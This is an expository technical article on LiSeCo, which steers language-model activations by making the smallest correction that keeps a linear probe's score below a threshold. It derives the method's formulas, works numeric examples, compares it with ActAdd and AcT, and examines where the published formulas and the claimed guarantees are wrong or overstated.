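# Smallest activation corrections that keep a linear probe's score in a safe range

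## Activations, linear probes and half-spaces

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. Some methods use a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations how likely the text is to be toxic, for example. When the estimate is too high, they shift the activations by the smallest amount that brings it back into a permitted range. The best-known method of this kind is LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), which Cheng and Amo Alonso introduced in 2024. It guarantees that the probe's estimate for the shifted activations is within the permitted range. How much this improves the text depends on whether the estimate is accurate and whether the text changes when the estimate does.

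### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then looks up a vector of d numbers for each token in an embedding table. GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, has d = 1,600, and in large models d reaches the tens of thousands.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer after the embedding as an attention step, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, followed by a small feed-forward network. Each step adds its output to the token's current vector. A token's vector after layer t is therefore its original embedding plus everything the layers up to t have added. This vector is called the activation and written x_t, where the subscript always refers to the layer, not the token. After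 the last layer, T, an unembedding matrix turns the final token's activation into one number per vocabulary entry, and the model converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token.

In symbols, with E for the embedding, ℓ for the layers and U for the unembedding, a text s runs through the model as

x_0 = E(s), x_(t+1) = ℓ_(t+1)(x_t), output = U(x_T).

The notation hides the fact that attention also draws on the activations of earlier tokens, but it is good enough for most purposes here.

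Suppose that someone stops the computation after layer t, adds a vector θ to the activation, and lets the model continue from x_t + θ. This shifts the activation at layer t by exactly θ, but the effect on later layers is harder to describe. Since layers only add to the running sum, θ remains part of it unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components cancel earlier contributions in this way. The later layers also compute their own contributions from the altered activation, and those computations are nonlinear. Attention then carries the change to tokens that the model has yet to write.

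### Training a probe

The linear probe comes from work on image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer to predict the same classes as the network. They compared these probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image model, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. No layer can add information about the image that was absent from the layer below, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to extract.

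For a language model the procedure is as follows. One collects texts with labels, 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, or else a number in between from an attribute scorer (an external classifier that rates finished text). One runs each text through the model and records the last token's activation at layer t. The last token is the usual choice because a token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so no other position has access to the whole text. Then one looks for a list of d weights W and a single number b, the offset, such that

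p = σ(W·x_t + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

comes as close as possible to the labels. W·x_t is the weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the interval from 0 to 1. Closeness here means low cross-entropy, a penalty that for a text with label 1 equals −ln p. A score of 0.9 on such a text costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, and training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Each layer needs its own probe, since the direction that corresponds to a concept can drift from one layer to the next, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

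The output p is the probe's score. The quantity inside the sigmoid, W·x_t + b, is the logit, or log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A logit of 0 means a score of 0.5, 2.2 means about 0.9, and −4.6 means about 0.01. Each weight is how much the logit rises when the corresponding activation entry rises by one. The offset b is the logit of an all-zero activation. Cheng and Amo Alonso write their probes without an offset, which, taken literally, forces the boundary between scores above and below 0.5 to pass through the origin.

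### Why a threshold gives a half-space

Suppose the user permits scores up to some threshold α. The sigmoid always increases, so a score of at most α is the same thing as a logit of at most a fixed number:

W·x + b ≤ ln(α/(1−α)).

The activations for which the two sides are equal form a flat boundary at right angles to W. With two-dimensional activations it is a line, with three a plane, and with d dimensions a hyperplane. The activations that satisfy the inequality are all the points on one side of it, which is what mathematicians call a half-space. This half-space is the allowed region. (If the user also sets a minimum score, the allowed region is the slab between two parallel boundaries.)

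In a toy case with d = 2, W = (3, −1), b = −1 and α = 0.2, the largest permitted logit is ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39. The activation (1, 0.5) has logit 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and score 0.82, so it is on the disallowed side of the boundary. The activation (0, 1) has logit −2 and score 0.12, so it is allowed. Lowering α would move the boundary parallel to itself and shrink the allowed region.

The length of W matters as well as its direction. Multiplying W and b by three leaves the 0.5 boundary where it was, because three times zero is zero, but moves every other boundary to a third of its former distance from the 0.5 boundary. The rescaled probe still classifies the same texts as more likely toxic than not, but its "at most 1% likely" region starts in a different place.

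### Calibration is not accuracy

Which of the two is right about the 1% is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Similarly, a toxicity probe is calibrated if, among the texts with score p, a fraction p are toxic.

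Accuracy measures only how often the probe's score is on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose there are two groups of 100 comments, with 80 toxic comments in the first and 20 in the second. Three hypothetical probes each give all comments within a group the same score.

| Probe | Score for first group (80% toxic) | Score for second group (20% toxic) | Accuracy | Gap between score and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
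| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.19 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |

Probe C is perfectly calibrated but useless. Probes A and B have the same accuracy, since B is A with its weights and offset multiplied by about 3.3. They give different results, however, if a user wants to keep every activation's score at or below 0.05. Both groups exceed that limit with probe A, but the second group scores below it with probe B and is left uncorrected, although one in five of its comments is toxic. The last column is a simple case of expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by score, taking the gap between average score and observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps in proportion to bin size.

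Overconfidence like B's is a common result of training. Guo and colleagues found that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy by making the network more confident. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse. They studied deep image and document classifiers, not probes on language models, but the same can happen to a probe with thousands of weights and comparatively few training texts. If W separates the training set perfectly, making it longer always lowers the loss.

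Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct calibration. It divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. For probe B the constant would be about 3.3, which would turn it into probe A. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that temperature scaling changes confidence but not accuracy. The correction holds only for data like the held-out data, because calibration is relative to a distribution of inputs. Both calibration and accuracy tend to deteriorate when the inputs change, though the same study found that in some newer image models calibration deteriorates slowly enough that the loss of accuracy matters more.

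### Reading a concept and changing it

The case for linear probes usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. This can mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three. On the oldest reading, word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all differ by roughly parallel vectors. The other two are claims about what one can do with a direction:

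- one can read the concept along it, meaning that a linear probe recovers the concept from the activation;
- one can change the concept along it, meaning that adding a vector in that direction alters the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

The direction for changing a concept need not be the direction for reading it, and a probe is trained only to find the direction for reading. The mathematics of Park and colleagues gives a reason that applies even in the ideal case. Suppose activations have two entries, the logit for "female rather than male" is x₁ + x₂, and the logit for "French rather than English" is x₂. The direction for reading gender is then (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) to the activation raises the gender logit by 2, but it also raises the French logit by 1. To change gender and nothing else, one has to add a multiple of (1, 0).

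Park and colleagues show that the two directions coincide if length and angle are defined by what they call a causal inner product, which puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Euclidean length is not the only reasonable choice, because applying an invertible linear map to the final activations and undoing it in the unembedding can change which points are close together without changing the model's predictions.

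Another difficulty is that a trained probe uses whatever helps it predict. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in the training set were disproportionately about men, a probe could build that correlation into its weights. Similarly, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a steering vector estimated from a finite set of contrasting examples can pick up other factors that co-occur with the concept. There may also be too many concepts for the available dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest example, three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be at right angles, so an intervention on one inevitably disturbs others.

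Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the distinction as one between formation and use. A probe tests whether a concept has become linearly decodable at some layer, but only an intervention can test whether the model's later computation uses it. Alain and Bengio found that in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the activations of the random layers. The digit was easier to decode from those activations even though the network had not yet learned to use them.

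The hypothesis also doesn't hold for every concept. Lee and colleagues list concepts with a different geometry, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white" on its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%, so a failed probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong concept. They recommend stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, concept and dataset at a time. This seems right, particularly since the theorems of Park and colleagues cover only the final layer, while most successful steering happens in the middle layers.

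*From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering can still work without perfect linearity, as long as there are places in the model where adding a vector has a predictable effect on behaviour. This is a reasonable position, but it means that the second claim has to be tested by experiment for each concept.

### Fixed steering, and why one would want something else

The simplest way to act on the second claim is to choose one vector and always add it. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) do this in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, using a method called Activation Addition (ActAdd). They run two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtract the second prompt's activations at a chosen layer from the first's. They then multiply the difference by a strength c and add it to the activations of the user's prompt at that layer. The model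 originally completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." With many examples on each side instead of one, the mean of the first class minus the mean of the second is the difference-in-means direction.

ActAdd needs only a single pair of prompts and no training, and at modest strength it can be fairly harmless. A vector for the topic of weddings made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings without making it worse on unrelated ones. The trade-off was worse when ActAdd was used to reduce toxicity. For OPT, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, Turner and colleagues report that average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a disfluency score, where lower is better, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. For Llama 3 both changes were small: toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108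 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7. We can't tell from these averages how much of the fluency loss occurred in continuations that were harmless to begin with.

A fixed vector takes no account of the current activation, so it can move some activations too far and others not far enough. Suppose the allowed region is everything with a logit of at most 0, and the vector lowers every logit by 3. An activation at 1 moves to −2, further than necessary. An activation at −4 was already allowed and moves to −7 for no benefit. An activation at 5 moves only to 2, where the score is still 0.88. A larger c would bring this last activation into the region but push the other two even further. The effect on behaviour may also not grow in proportion to c. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that it was roughly linear at small strengths and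 tapered off at larger ones.

Cheng and Amo Alonso make the same complaint about ActAdd, that it applies an intervention of fixed size without checking whether the activation needs one. The user can make this check with the probe's logit, which shows whether an activation is already in the allowed region and so needs no correction. If the activation is outside that region, the user can see how far the logit has to fall.

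## LiSeCo: deriving the smallest correction at one layer

An activation has thousands of entries, and infinitely many changes to them would lower the logit by a given amount. LiSeCo picks the shortest such change. *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) derives it from optimal control, the branch of mathematics that deals with steering a system over time while minimizing some quantity, such as the fuel a spacecraft uses to reach a given orbit.

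### Layers as time steps

In LiSeCo the system is the activation, and each layer counts as one time step. After every layer t the controller may add a correction θ_t. Writing p_t for the probe's score at layer t, the full problem is to find the corrections θ_1, …, θ_T that minimise

‖θ_1‖² + ‖θ_2‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

subject to three conditions:

- p_t(x_t + θ_t) ≤ α at every layer (the score constraint);
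- x_(t+1) = ℓ_(t+1)(x_t + θ_t) (the dynamics);
- x_0 = E(s) (the starting point, which depends on the prompt).

The sum of squared lengths is a stand-in for text quality, assuming that a model whose activations barely change will write about as well as before. The score constraint is hard, so the score may not exceed α even if that would allow shorter corrections. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods such as Plug and Play, which included the unwanted attribute in the quantity they optimised and so gave no firm limit. The dynamics link the corrections across layers, since each layer starts from the corrected output of the one before.

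The textbook method for such a problem is dynamic programming, which works backwards. It finds the best last correction for any activation that might reach that layer, then the best second-to-last correction given that, and so on. This is impractical for a language model. The layer maps are highly non-convex, so the solution has no formula and a numerical search may stop at a local optimum. The search would also slow generation because it needs gradients through the model.

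Cheng and colleagues therefore drop the dynamics and solve a separate problem at each layer:

minimise ‖θ_t‖² subject to p_t(x_t + θ_t) ≤ α.

The model still follows the dynamics, so the activation x_t in this problem is the one that arrives at layer t, including the effects of all earlier corrections. However, LiSeCo computes θ_t without accounting for how later layers will transform it.

A toy model with two layers and one-entry activations shows how correcting each layer separately can increase the sum of squared corrections. Suppose the activation after the first layer is 1, the upper limit there, so LiSeCo adds nothing. The second layer triples the activation to 3, but the limit there is 2, so LiSeCo adds −1, and the sum of squares is 1. A method that plans across both layers would add −0.3 at the first layer, even though the activation there was already allowed. The second layer would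 then produce 2.1 and need only −0.1 more to meet its limit, so the sum would be 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, a tenth of LiSeCo's.

Even with this simplification, LiSeCo can always meet the score constraints unless the probe's weights are all zero, because a correction can have any length and direction. In many other control problems, acting one step at a time can make later constraints impossible to meet, as when a driver enters a bend too fast for any later steering to keep the car on the road.

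Cheng and colleagues accept the loss of overall optimality because nobody could guarantee a global optimum anyway, and because the objective they minimize is only a proxy for similarity to the original model. This seems fair, but it means that each correction is optimal for the activation it receives, while the sequence of corrections may not be. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, criticize existing steering methods for neglecting later layers in this way.

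### Deriving the formula

From here on the derivation concerns a single layer, so the subscript t can go. Let z = W·x + b be the activation's logit and c = ln(α/(1−α)) the highest permitted logit. As before, the limit on the score amounts to a limit on the logit, W·(x + θ) + b ≤ c, or

W·θ ≤ c − z.

This is a linear condition on θ. If z ≤ c, the activation is already allowed, so the smallest correction is θ = 0.

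If z > c, the correction has to lower the logit by at least z − c. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much a vector of given length can do: |W·θ| is at most ‖W‖ times ‖θ‖, with equality only if θ is parallel to W. Any permitted correction therefore has length at least (z − c)/‖W‖. Only one vector has exactly this length and lowers the logit enough:

θ = ((c − z)/‖W‖²) W.

Because W·W = ‖W‖², we get W·θ = c − z, so the corrected logit is exactly c and the corrected score is exactly α. θ is the smallest correction that achieves this because any component at right angles to W would add length without affecting the score.

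Cheng and colleagues reach the same formula through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequality constraints. When z > c, the Lagrangian is ‖θ‖² + λ(z + W·θ − c), where λ is the multiplier. Setting its derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ = −(λ/2)W, and requiring the logit to equal c gives λ = 2(z − c)/‖W‖². The KKT conditions are in general only necessary for an optimum, but they are also sufficient here because minimising a squared length over a half-space is a convex problem. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the squared length of the correction grows as the user lowers the permitted logit.

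This derivation uses Euclidean length. Under a different measure of length, the shortest correction would generally point in a different direction. The choice of measure matters when the direction that predicts a concept is not the one that controls it.

### A worked example

Take W = (3, 4), no offset, and x = (1, 0.5). The logit is 3 + 2 = 5 and the score 0.993. The length of W is 5, so ‖W‖² = 25. For α = 0.1 the highest permitted logit is ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.197, and the formula gives

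θ = ((−2.197 − 5)/25) · (3, 4) ≈ (−0.864, −1.152).

This correction has length 7.197/5 ≈ 1.44. The corrected activation is about (0.136, −0.652), and its logit is 0.409 − 2.606 = −2.197, as required. Reaching the same score by changing only the second entry would mean lowering it by 7.197/4 ≈ 1.80, or by 2.40 if only the first entry changed.

| α | Permitted logit | Correction θ | Length | Corrected activation |
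|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | (−0.600, −0.800) | 1.00 | (0.400, −0.300) |
| 0.1 | −2.197 | (−0.864, −1.152) | 1.44 | (0.136, −0.652) |
| 0.005 | −5.293 | (−1.235, −1.647) | 2.06 | (−0.235, −1.147) |

Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.005 makes the limit twenty times stricter but the correction only 43% longer. For small α the permitted logit is close to ln α, so with this W, dividing α by ten again adds about 2.3/5 = 0.46 to the length. The length therefore grows slowly as α approaches zero, though without limit.

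### Ranges and offsets

In 2024 Cheng and colleagues limited the score only from above. A later version of the paper, by Cheng and Amo Alonso, also allows a lower limit, so that the score has to stay between α_min and α_max. With c_min and c_max for the corresponding logits, the correction is

| Logit before correction | θ |
|---|---|
| z > c_max | ((c_max − z)/‖W‖²) W |
| z < c_min | ((c_min − z)/‖W‖²) W |
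| c_min ≤ z ≤ c_max | 0 |

An activation's score cannot be above the upper limit and below the lower one at once, so at most one of the two corrections applies. Setting α_min = 0 or α_max = 1 turns off the correction at that limit, because no finite logit gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided range to switch the language of a text. If the score is the probability of Spanish, setting the range from 0.9 to 1 pushes the activation towards Spanish whenever the score is below 0.9.

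The published formulas use W·x where the derivation above uses z = W·x + b. They are correct for a probe without an offset, but for a probe with one, they shift the corrected logit by b. In the worked example with b = 1 and α = 0.1, the logit would be −1.197 instead of −2.197, and the score would be 0.23 instead of 0.1.

b is often treated as the weight of an extra activation entry that always equals 1. The correction cannot change that entry, so ‖W‖² must not include b².

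### Signs and inverses

Implementing LiSeCo from the papers requires checking which class W favours, because that determines the sign of the target logit. In the 2024 version, the probe has one output for each class, and w is the non-toxic weights minus the toxic ones. The toxicity score is then 1/(1 + e^(w·x)), which falls as w·x rises, and the target logit is ln(1/α − 1). In this derivation W points towards toxicity, so the target logit is the negative of that, ln(α/(1−α)).

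The later version covers both conventions by writing the score as ν(W·x), where ν is any strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function. The target for W·x is always ν⁻¹(α), the input for which ν gives α. The formula in the appendix theorem has ν(α) instead, which is clearly a misprint, since the line of the proof just before it has the correct ν⁻¹. With the sigmoid and α = 0.1, the misprinted formula would give a corrected logit of ν(0.1) ≈ 0.52 and a score of 0.63. For α = 0.005 the score would still be 0.62, so the threshold would hardly matter. The proof also names the upper limit's multiplier in the case where the lower limit applies, but this does not affect the result.

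The formula that Michaelov and colleagues give has a more consequential slip. They set the target for W·x to ln(1/α − 1) but test whether σ(W·x) is too high, and σ usually means the increasing sigmoid. With that sigmoid, the correction brings the score to 1 − α instead of α. For α = 0.1, an activation with score 0.993 would move only to 0.9, and one with score 0.5 would move up to 0.9. The formula is correct if σ is the probability of the class that W points away from, as in the 2024 version. Their code presumably has the right sign, since their method switched the language in many cases.

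### The algorithm during generation

The user trains the probes once, before any text generation, and computes ‖W‖² and the permitted logits for each layer. The rest happens while the model writes. For each new token:

1. The model computes the next layer's activation for the last token.
2. The program takes the weighted sum W·x + b with that layer's probe.
3. If the logit is within the permitted range, the activation goes on to the next layer unchanged.
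4. Otherwise the program adds θ from the formula, and the next layer starts from x + θ.
5. After the last layer the model chooses a token, and the procedure starts again with the longer text.

The program can apply these steps at all layers or only some. At each chosen layer, it computes one weighted sum and, if the logit is out of range, adds one vector to the activation. It needs no gradients. This extra arithmetic is small compared with the layer's own, which multiplies the activation by several large matrices.

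The measured delay is somewhat larger than expected from the arithmetic. In the 2024 experiments, the average time per token rose by 8% to 17%, from 0.095 to 0.109 seconds for Pythia-6.9B, from 0.113 to 0.132 for Llama-3-8B, and from 0.157 to 0.169 for Mistral-7B. Cheng and colleagues attribute the increases to the check at each layer.

### The correction as a projection

The geometry is easier to see in the corrected activation than in the correction. For an activation above the upper limit,

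x + θ = (I − WWᵀ/‖W‖²) x + ((c − b)/‖W‖²) W,

where I is the identity matrix and WWᵀ/‖W‖² is the matrix that extracts the part of x along W. The formula removes that part and puts a fixed amount in its place. A matrix multiplication plus a constant vector is an affine map. This one is also a projection, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing, because the activation is already on the boundary. (The later version of the LiSeCo paper states this result with ‖W‖ in place of ‖W‖² in the constant term, although its own proof has the square. In the worked example that would make the constant five times too long.)

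LiSeCo leaves the part of x at right angles to W unchanged, but it gives every activation it corrects the same component along W. For example, the activations (1, 0.5) and (4, 4.5) have logits of 5 and 30, but for α = 0.1 LiSeCo moves both to (0.136, −0.652) because they differ only along W. If that direction also carried information about something other than toxicity, the correction removes that information from the activation at this layer. Projecting onto a half-space never moves two activations further apart, so the correction does not magnify small differences between inputs at this layer.

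### Comparison with fixed steering and transport maps

In this notation, fixed steering is θ = κv, with a constant vector v and strength κ. LiSeCo also uses a fixed direction at each layer, but it computes the strength from the activation, and the strength can be zero. A variant of Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is particularly close to LiSeCo. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) describes this variant as taking its direction from a linear classifier and adding it at constant strength. That strength can need tuning for each model and task. In the paper's experiments, the best strength for reducing toxicity was 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B, and for truthfulness it was 2 on both.

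Rodríguez and colleagues propose Activation Transport (AcT), which also makes the change depend on the activation but has no probe and no threshold. It takes its name from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For each activation entry separately, AcT collects the values from a set of source texts, such as toxic ones, and from a set of target texts. It sorts both lists, matches the smallest value with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and fits a straight line through the matched values. The new value of an entry a is

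T(a) = ωa + β.

Suppose the source values for an entry are 0, 2 and 4 and the target values are 1, 2 and 3. The line through the matched values has slope ω = 0.5 and constant β = 1, so 0 goes to 1 and 4 goes to 3. In general, the least-squares slope is Σãb̃/Σã², where ã and b̃ are the sorted source and target values minus their means. The published formula has b̃² in the denominator, which in this example would give a slope of 2 and spread the values out to −2, 2 and 6 instead of drawing them together.

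A strength λ between 0 and 1 mixes the old value with the new one. When AcT reduces a concept, it changes only values within the range that occurred in the source texts, because the fitted line is unreliable outside it. Rodríguez and colleagues also fit the layers in order, with the earlier maps already in place, so each map is fitted to the activations its layer will receive. LiSeCo instead trains its probes on uncorrected activations. A later method, *LinEAS* (2025), trains the linear maps for all layers jointly, using one overall loss.

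Cheng and Amo Alonso compare LiSeCo with AcT by writing both corrections as θ = Mx + β. For LiSeCo, M = −WWᵀ/‖W‖², a rank-one matrix that changes the activation in a single direction. For AcT, they take M to be the diagonal matrix of the slopes ω, but M should have ω − 1 on the diagonal because T(a) is the new value, not the change. With this fixed, the comparison shows that AcT can change each entry by a different rule but without regard to the others, while LiSeCo makes one coordinated change across all entries.

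AcT is designed to reproduce the spread of the target activations, whereas LiSeCo moves every disallowed activation just to the boundary. Only LiSeCo guarantees a probe score and leaves allowed activations unchanged. AcT has an advantage if unusual activations harm the text, a concern Rodríguez and colleagues raise about constant shifts. LiSeCo puts all corrected activations on one flat surface, which may be far from the usual activations of harmless texts if the threshold is very strict.

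Two of the advantages that Cheng and Amo Alonso claim over AcT are doubtful. They write that AcT needs aligned source and target pairs, but AcT sorts the activations, which makes alignment unnecessary. In one experiment, for example, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences containing a concept and 700 random sentences about other concepts. Cheng and Amo Alonso also write that AcT's general form requires more computation. But its maps can be merged with the model's own linear layers, at least when they apply to all values, and then they add no computation during generation. LiSeCo can't be merged like this because it has to check the activation first.

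Fitting AcT's slope, ω, did not always improve results. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a version with ω fixed at 1, which amounts to adding the difference in means. On Gemma2-2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56% with fitted slopes and to 0.54% with the slope fixed at 1. The fixed version also did less damage to the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. Fitted slopes did slightly better on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, with 26.0% correct against 25.1%. Letting the change depend on the activation therefore does not guarantee better results, though that dependence comes from a slope in AcT and from a threshold in LiSeCo.

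### Limiting the length instead of the score

LiSeCo fixes the score and makes the correction as short as possible. Cheng and colleagues also state the reverse problem, for users who care more about natural text: make the score as low as possible with a correction of length at most r. They left testing it to future work. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality solves this problem too. With W pointing towards the unwanted class, the best correction uses the whole permitted length in the opposite direction:

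θ = −r W/‖W‖.

The sign again depends on the convention. In the 2024 version, the weights pointed towards the non-toxic class, so a plus sign was right. The later version keeps the plus sign but describes the score as a toxicity measure that the user wants to minimise. It does not state that W points the other way. In the worked example with r = 1, the minus sign moves the activation to (0.4, −0.3), where the logit is 0 and the score is 0.5. The plus sign moves it to (1.6, 1.3), where the logit is 10 and the score is above 0.9999.

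The reverse solution does not depend on x, so it is fixed steering along the probe's direction and has the same drawbacks. It lowers every logit by r‖W‖. A user could cap LiSeCo's correction at length r to avoid very large changes, but the score would then reach α only for activations whose logit exceeds the limit by at most r‖W‖.

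## What the per-layer guarantee says and what it assumes

LiSeCo's guarantee covers one probe's score for one activation immediately after the correction. Any conclusion about the text the model then generates needs further assumptions, most of which are much harder to satisfy.

### The theorem

With W, b, α and the permitted logit c = ln(α/(1−α)) as before, the guarantee is as follows.

Theorem. Suppose that W ≠ 0 and 0 < α < 1. Then for every activation x, the LiSeCo correction θ satisfies

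σ(W·(x + θ) + b) = min(σ(W·x + b), α).

LiSeCo clips the score to at most α, and to at least α_min if the user also sets a lower limit. The derivation of the formula proves this.

At least one of the probe's weights must be nonzero, because otherwise every activation gets the same score. The threshold must be a score that the probe can give, which rules out 0 for a sigmoid. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic.

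The theorem needs no other assumptions, and its proof doesn't use the training data, the labels, the probe's accuracy or the language model. Since x can be any vector, the theorem applies at every corrected layer, however earlier corrections have changed the activation. But it doesn't cover what happens between layers. An activation that leaves layer 10 with a permitted score can come out of layer 11 with too high a score on the next probe, and LiSeCo then has to correct it again.

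### The guarantee holds for a useless probe

If someone chose the weights of a "toxicity probe" at random, its scores would be unrelated to toxicity, but LiSeCo would still bring every score down to 0.01 if the user asked for that.

The guarantee can hold without any reduction in toxicity, as the two-dimensional example from the previous section shows. The probe had W = (3, 4), and for α = 0.1 LiSeCo moved the activation (1, 0.5) to about (0.136, −0.652). Suppose that the toxicity of the text depends on a different weighted sum, 4x₁ − 3x₂, which is at right angles to W. This sum is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 before the correction and 0.544 + 1.956 = 2.5 after it, so the toxicity is unchanged even though the probe's score has fallen from 0.993 to 0.1, as guaranteed.

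The guarantee also doesn't limit how much a correction can damage the model's output. A correction has length (z − c)/‖W‖, so a probe with very small weights requires very large corrections. With W = (0.03, 0.04), the same activation has a logit of only 0.05, but lowering its score to 0.1 takes a correction of length 45, about forty times the activation's length. The theorem still holds, but a real model would probably produce nonsense after such a change.

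Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the guarantee by running LiSeCo with a series of narrow ranges, from 0.01 ± 0.01 up to 0.99 ± 0.01, and scoring the corrected activations with the same probes. The scores fell within the chosen range for every model and task. This test is a useful check on the implementation, especially for catching sign errors, which are easy to make. It is not evidence that the probes measure the right thing, because coin-toss probes would also pass it.

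Exact conditions on weighted sums of an activation are easy to satisfy. Cheng and Amo Alonso show in an appendix that LoReFT, a method that learns edits to activations from examples, also makes the smallest change that meets a linear condition. LoReFT moves each of several weighted sums of the activation exactly to a learned target. Even fixed steering changes the logit by an amount the user can compute in advance. LiSeCo differs from these methods in letting the user choose a limit on a meaningful score, so most of the guarantee's value depends on whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure.

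### Rounding at the boundary

A corrected activation lies exactly on the boundary of the allowed region, so even a small error can push it outside. In the worked example, rounding (0.136, −0.652) to two decimal places gives (0.14, −0.65), which has a logit of −2.18 and a score of 0.102, slightly above the limit of 0.1.

Language models round more finely than this. Many store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change an entry by up to 0.4%. A violation this small hardly matters in practice, but a program that checks the guarantee exactly may report it as a failure.

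A small safety margin solves the problem. If rounding changes no entry by more than ε, it changes the logit by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, ε is 0.005 and the absolute weights add up to 7, so a margin of 0.035 is enough. The correction then aims for a logit of −2.232 instead of the permitted −2.197, which lengthens it by 0.007. For a probe with thousands of weights, the worst case is larger, but rounding errors in opposite directions mostly cancel.

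### From "in probability" to activations only

The first version of the LiSeCo paper, from May 2024, claimed a guarantee "in probability". Cheng and colleagues also describe the intervention as "guaranteed (in-probability) to steer trajectories away from regions corresponding to undesired meanings" in their abstract for a 2024 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

The "probability" in LiSeCo's constraint is the probe's output, which is between 0 and 1 because the probe ends in a sigmoid. Computing it does not require counting toxic texts. In control engineering, a probabilistic guarantee normally refers to something random. For example, a drone's flight plan might keep the chance of hitting a wall below 1% across possible gusts of wind. LiSeCo's constraint involves no randomness, because the activation determines the correction and the corrected score. In many applications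 the model does choose its tokens at random, but that choice comes later and is not part of the constraint.

The theorem does not imply that at most a fraction α of the texts will be toxic, although Cheng and colleagues sometimes read it this way. In the 2024 paper they report that, except for Mistral, the threshold did not cap the percentage of toxic texts "as it theoretically should". They attribute this to probes that had only approximately learned what toxicity is, which may well be part of the explanation. But to guarantee such a cap, the probe would have to be calibrated on the activations that LiSeCo produces, not just on ordinary ones, and those activations would have to determine the text.

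The same paper also makes the narrower claim. In its discussion section, it says only that the method is guaranteed to stay within permitted regions of latent space (the space of activations), and it lists as a limitation the assumption that the probes match the true meaning of toxicity. The later version by Cheng and Amo Alonso makes this narrower claim the main one. Its abstract no longer includes "in probability", and the guarantee now covers the activations. The paper treats the effect on text as an empirical question and leaves to future work the conditions under which controlling activations also controls tokens.

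Some of the old ambiguity remains. The new abstract says that the region "corresponds to allowed semantics", but this is an assumption about the probe, not a result of the theorem. Cheng and Amo Alonso also write that the theoretical guarantees hold in-distribution, meaning for inputs like the training data. If the guarantees are about the probe score, this restriction is unnecessary, because LiSeCo limits the score for any input. If they are about text, the claim is too strong, because there is no proof that the text will be harmless even for in-distribution inputs.

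### What else has to be true

To get from a permitted score to acceptable text, at least the following would have to hold:

- A permitted score means that the activation really lacks the unwanted attribute, including when LiSeCo has just moved it.
- The later layers preserve the change instead of cancelling it or rebuilding the attribute from other information.
- The changed activation leads the model to choose different tokens, in the intended direction.
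- Keeping the activation within the allowed region at each token is enough to keep the finished text acceptable.

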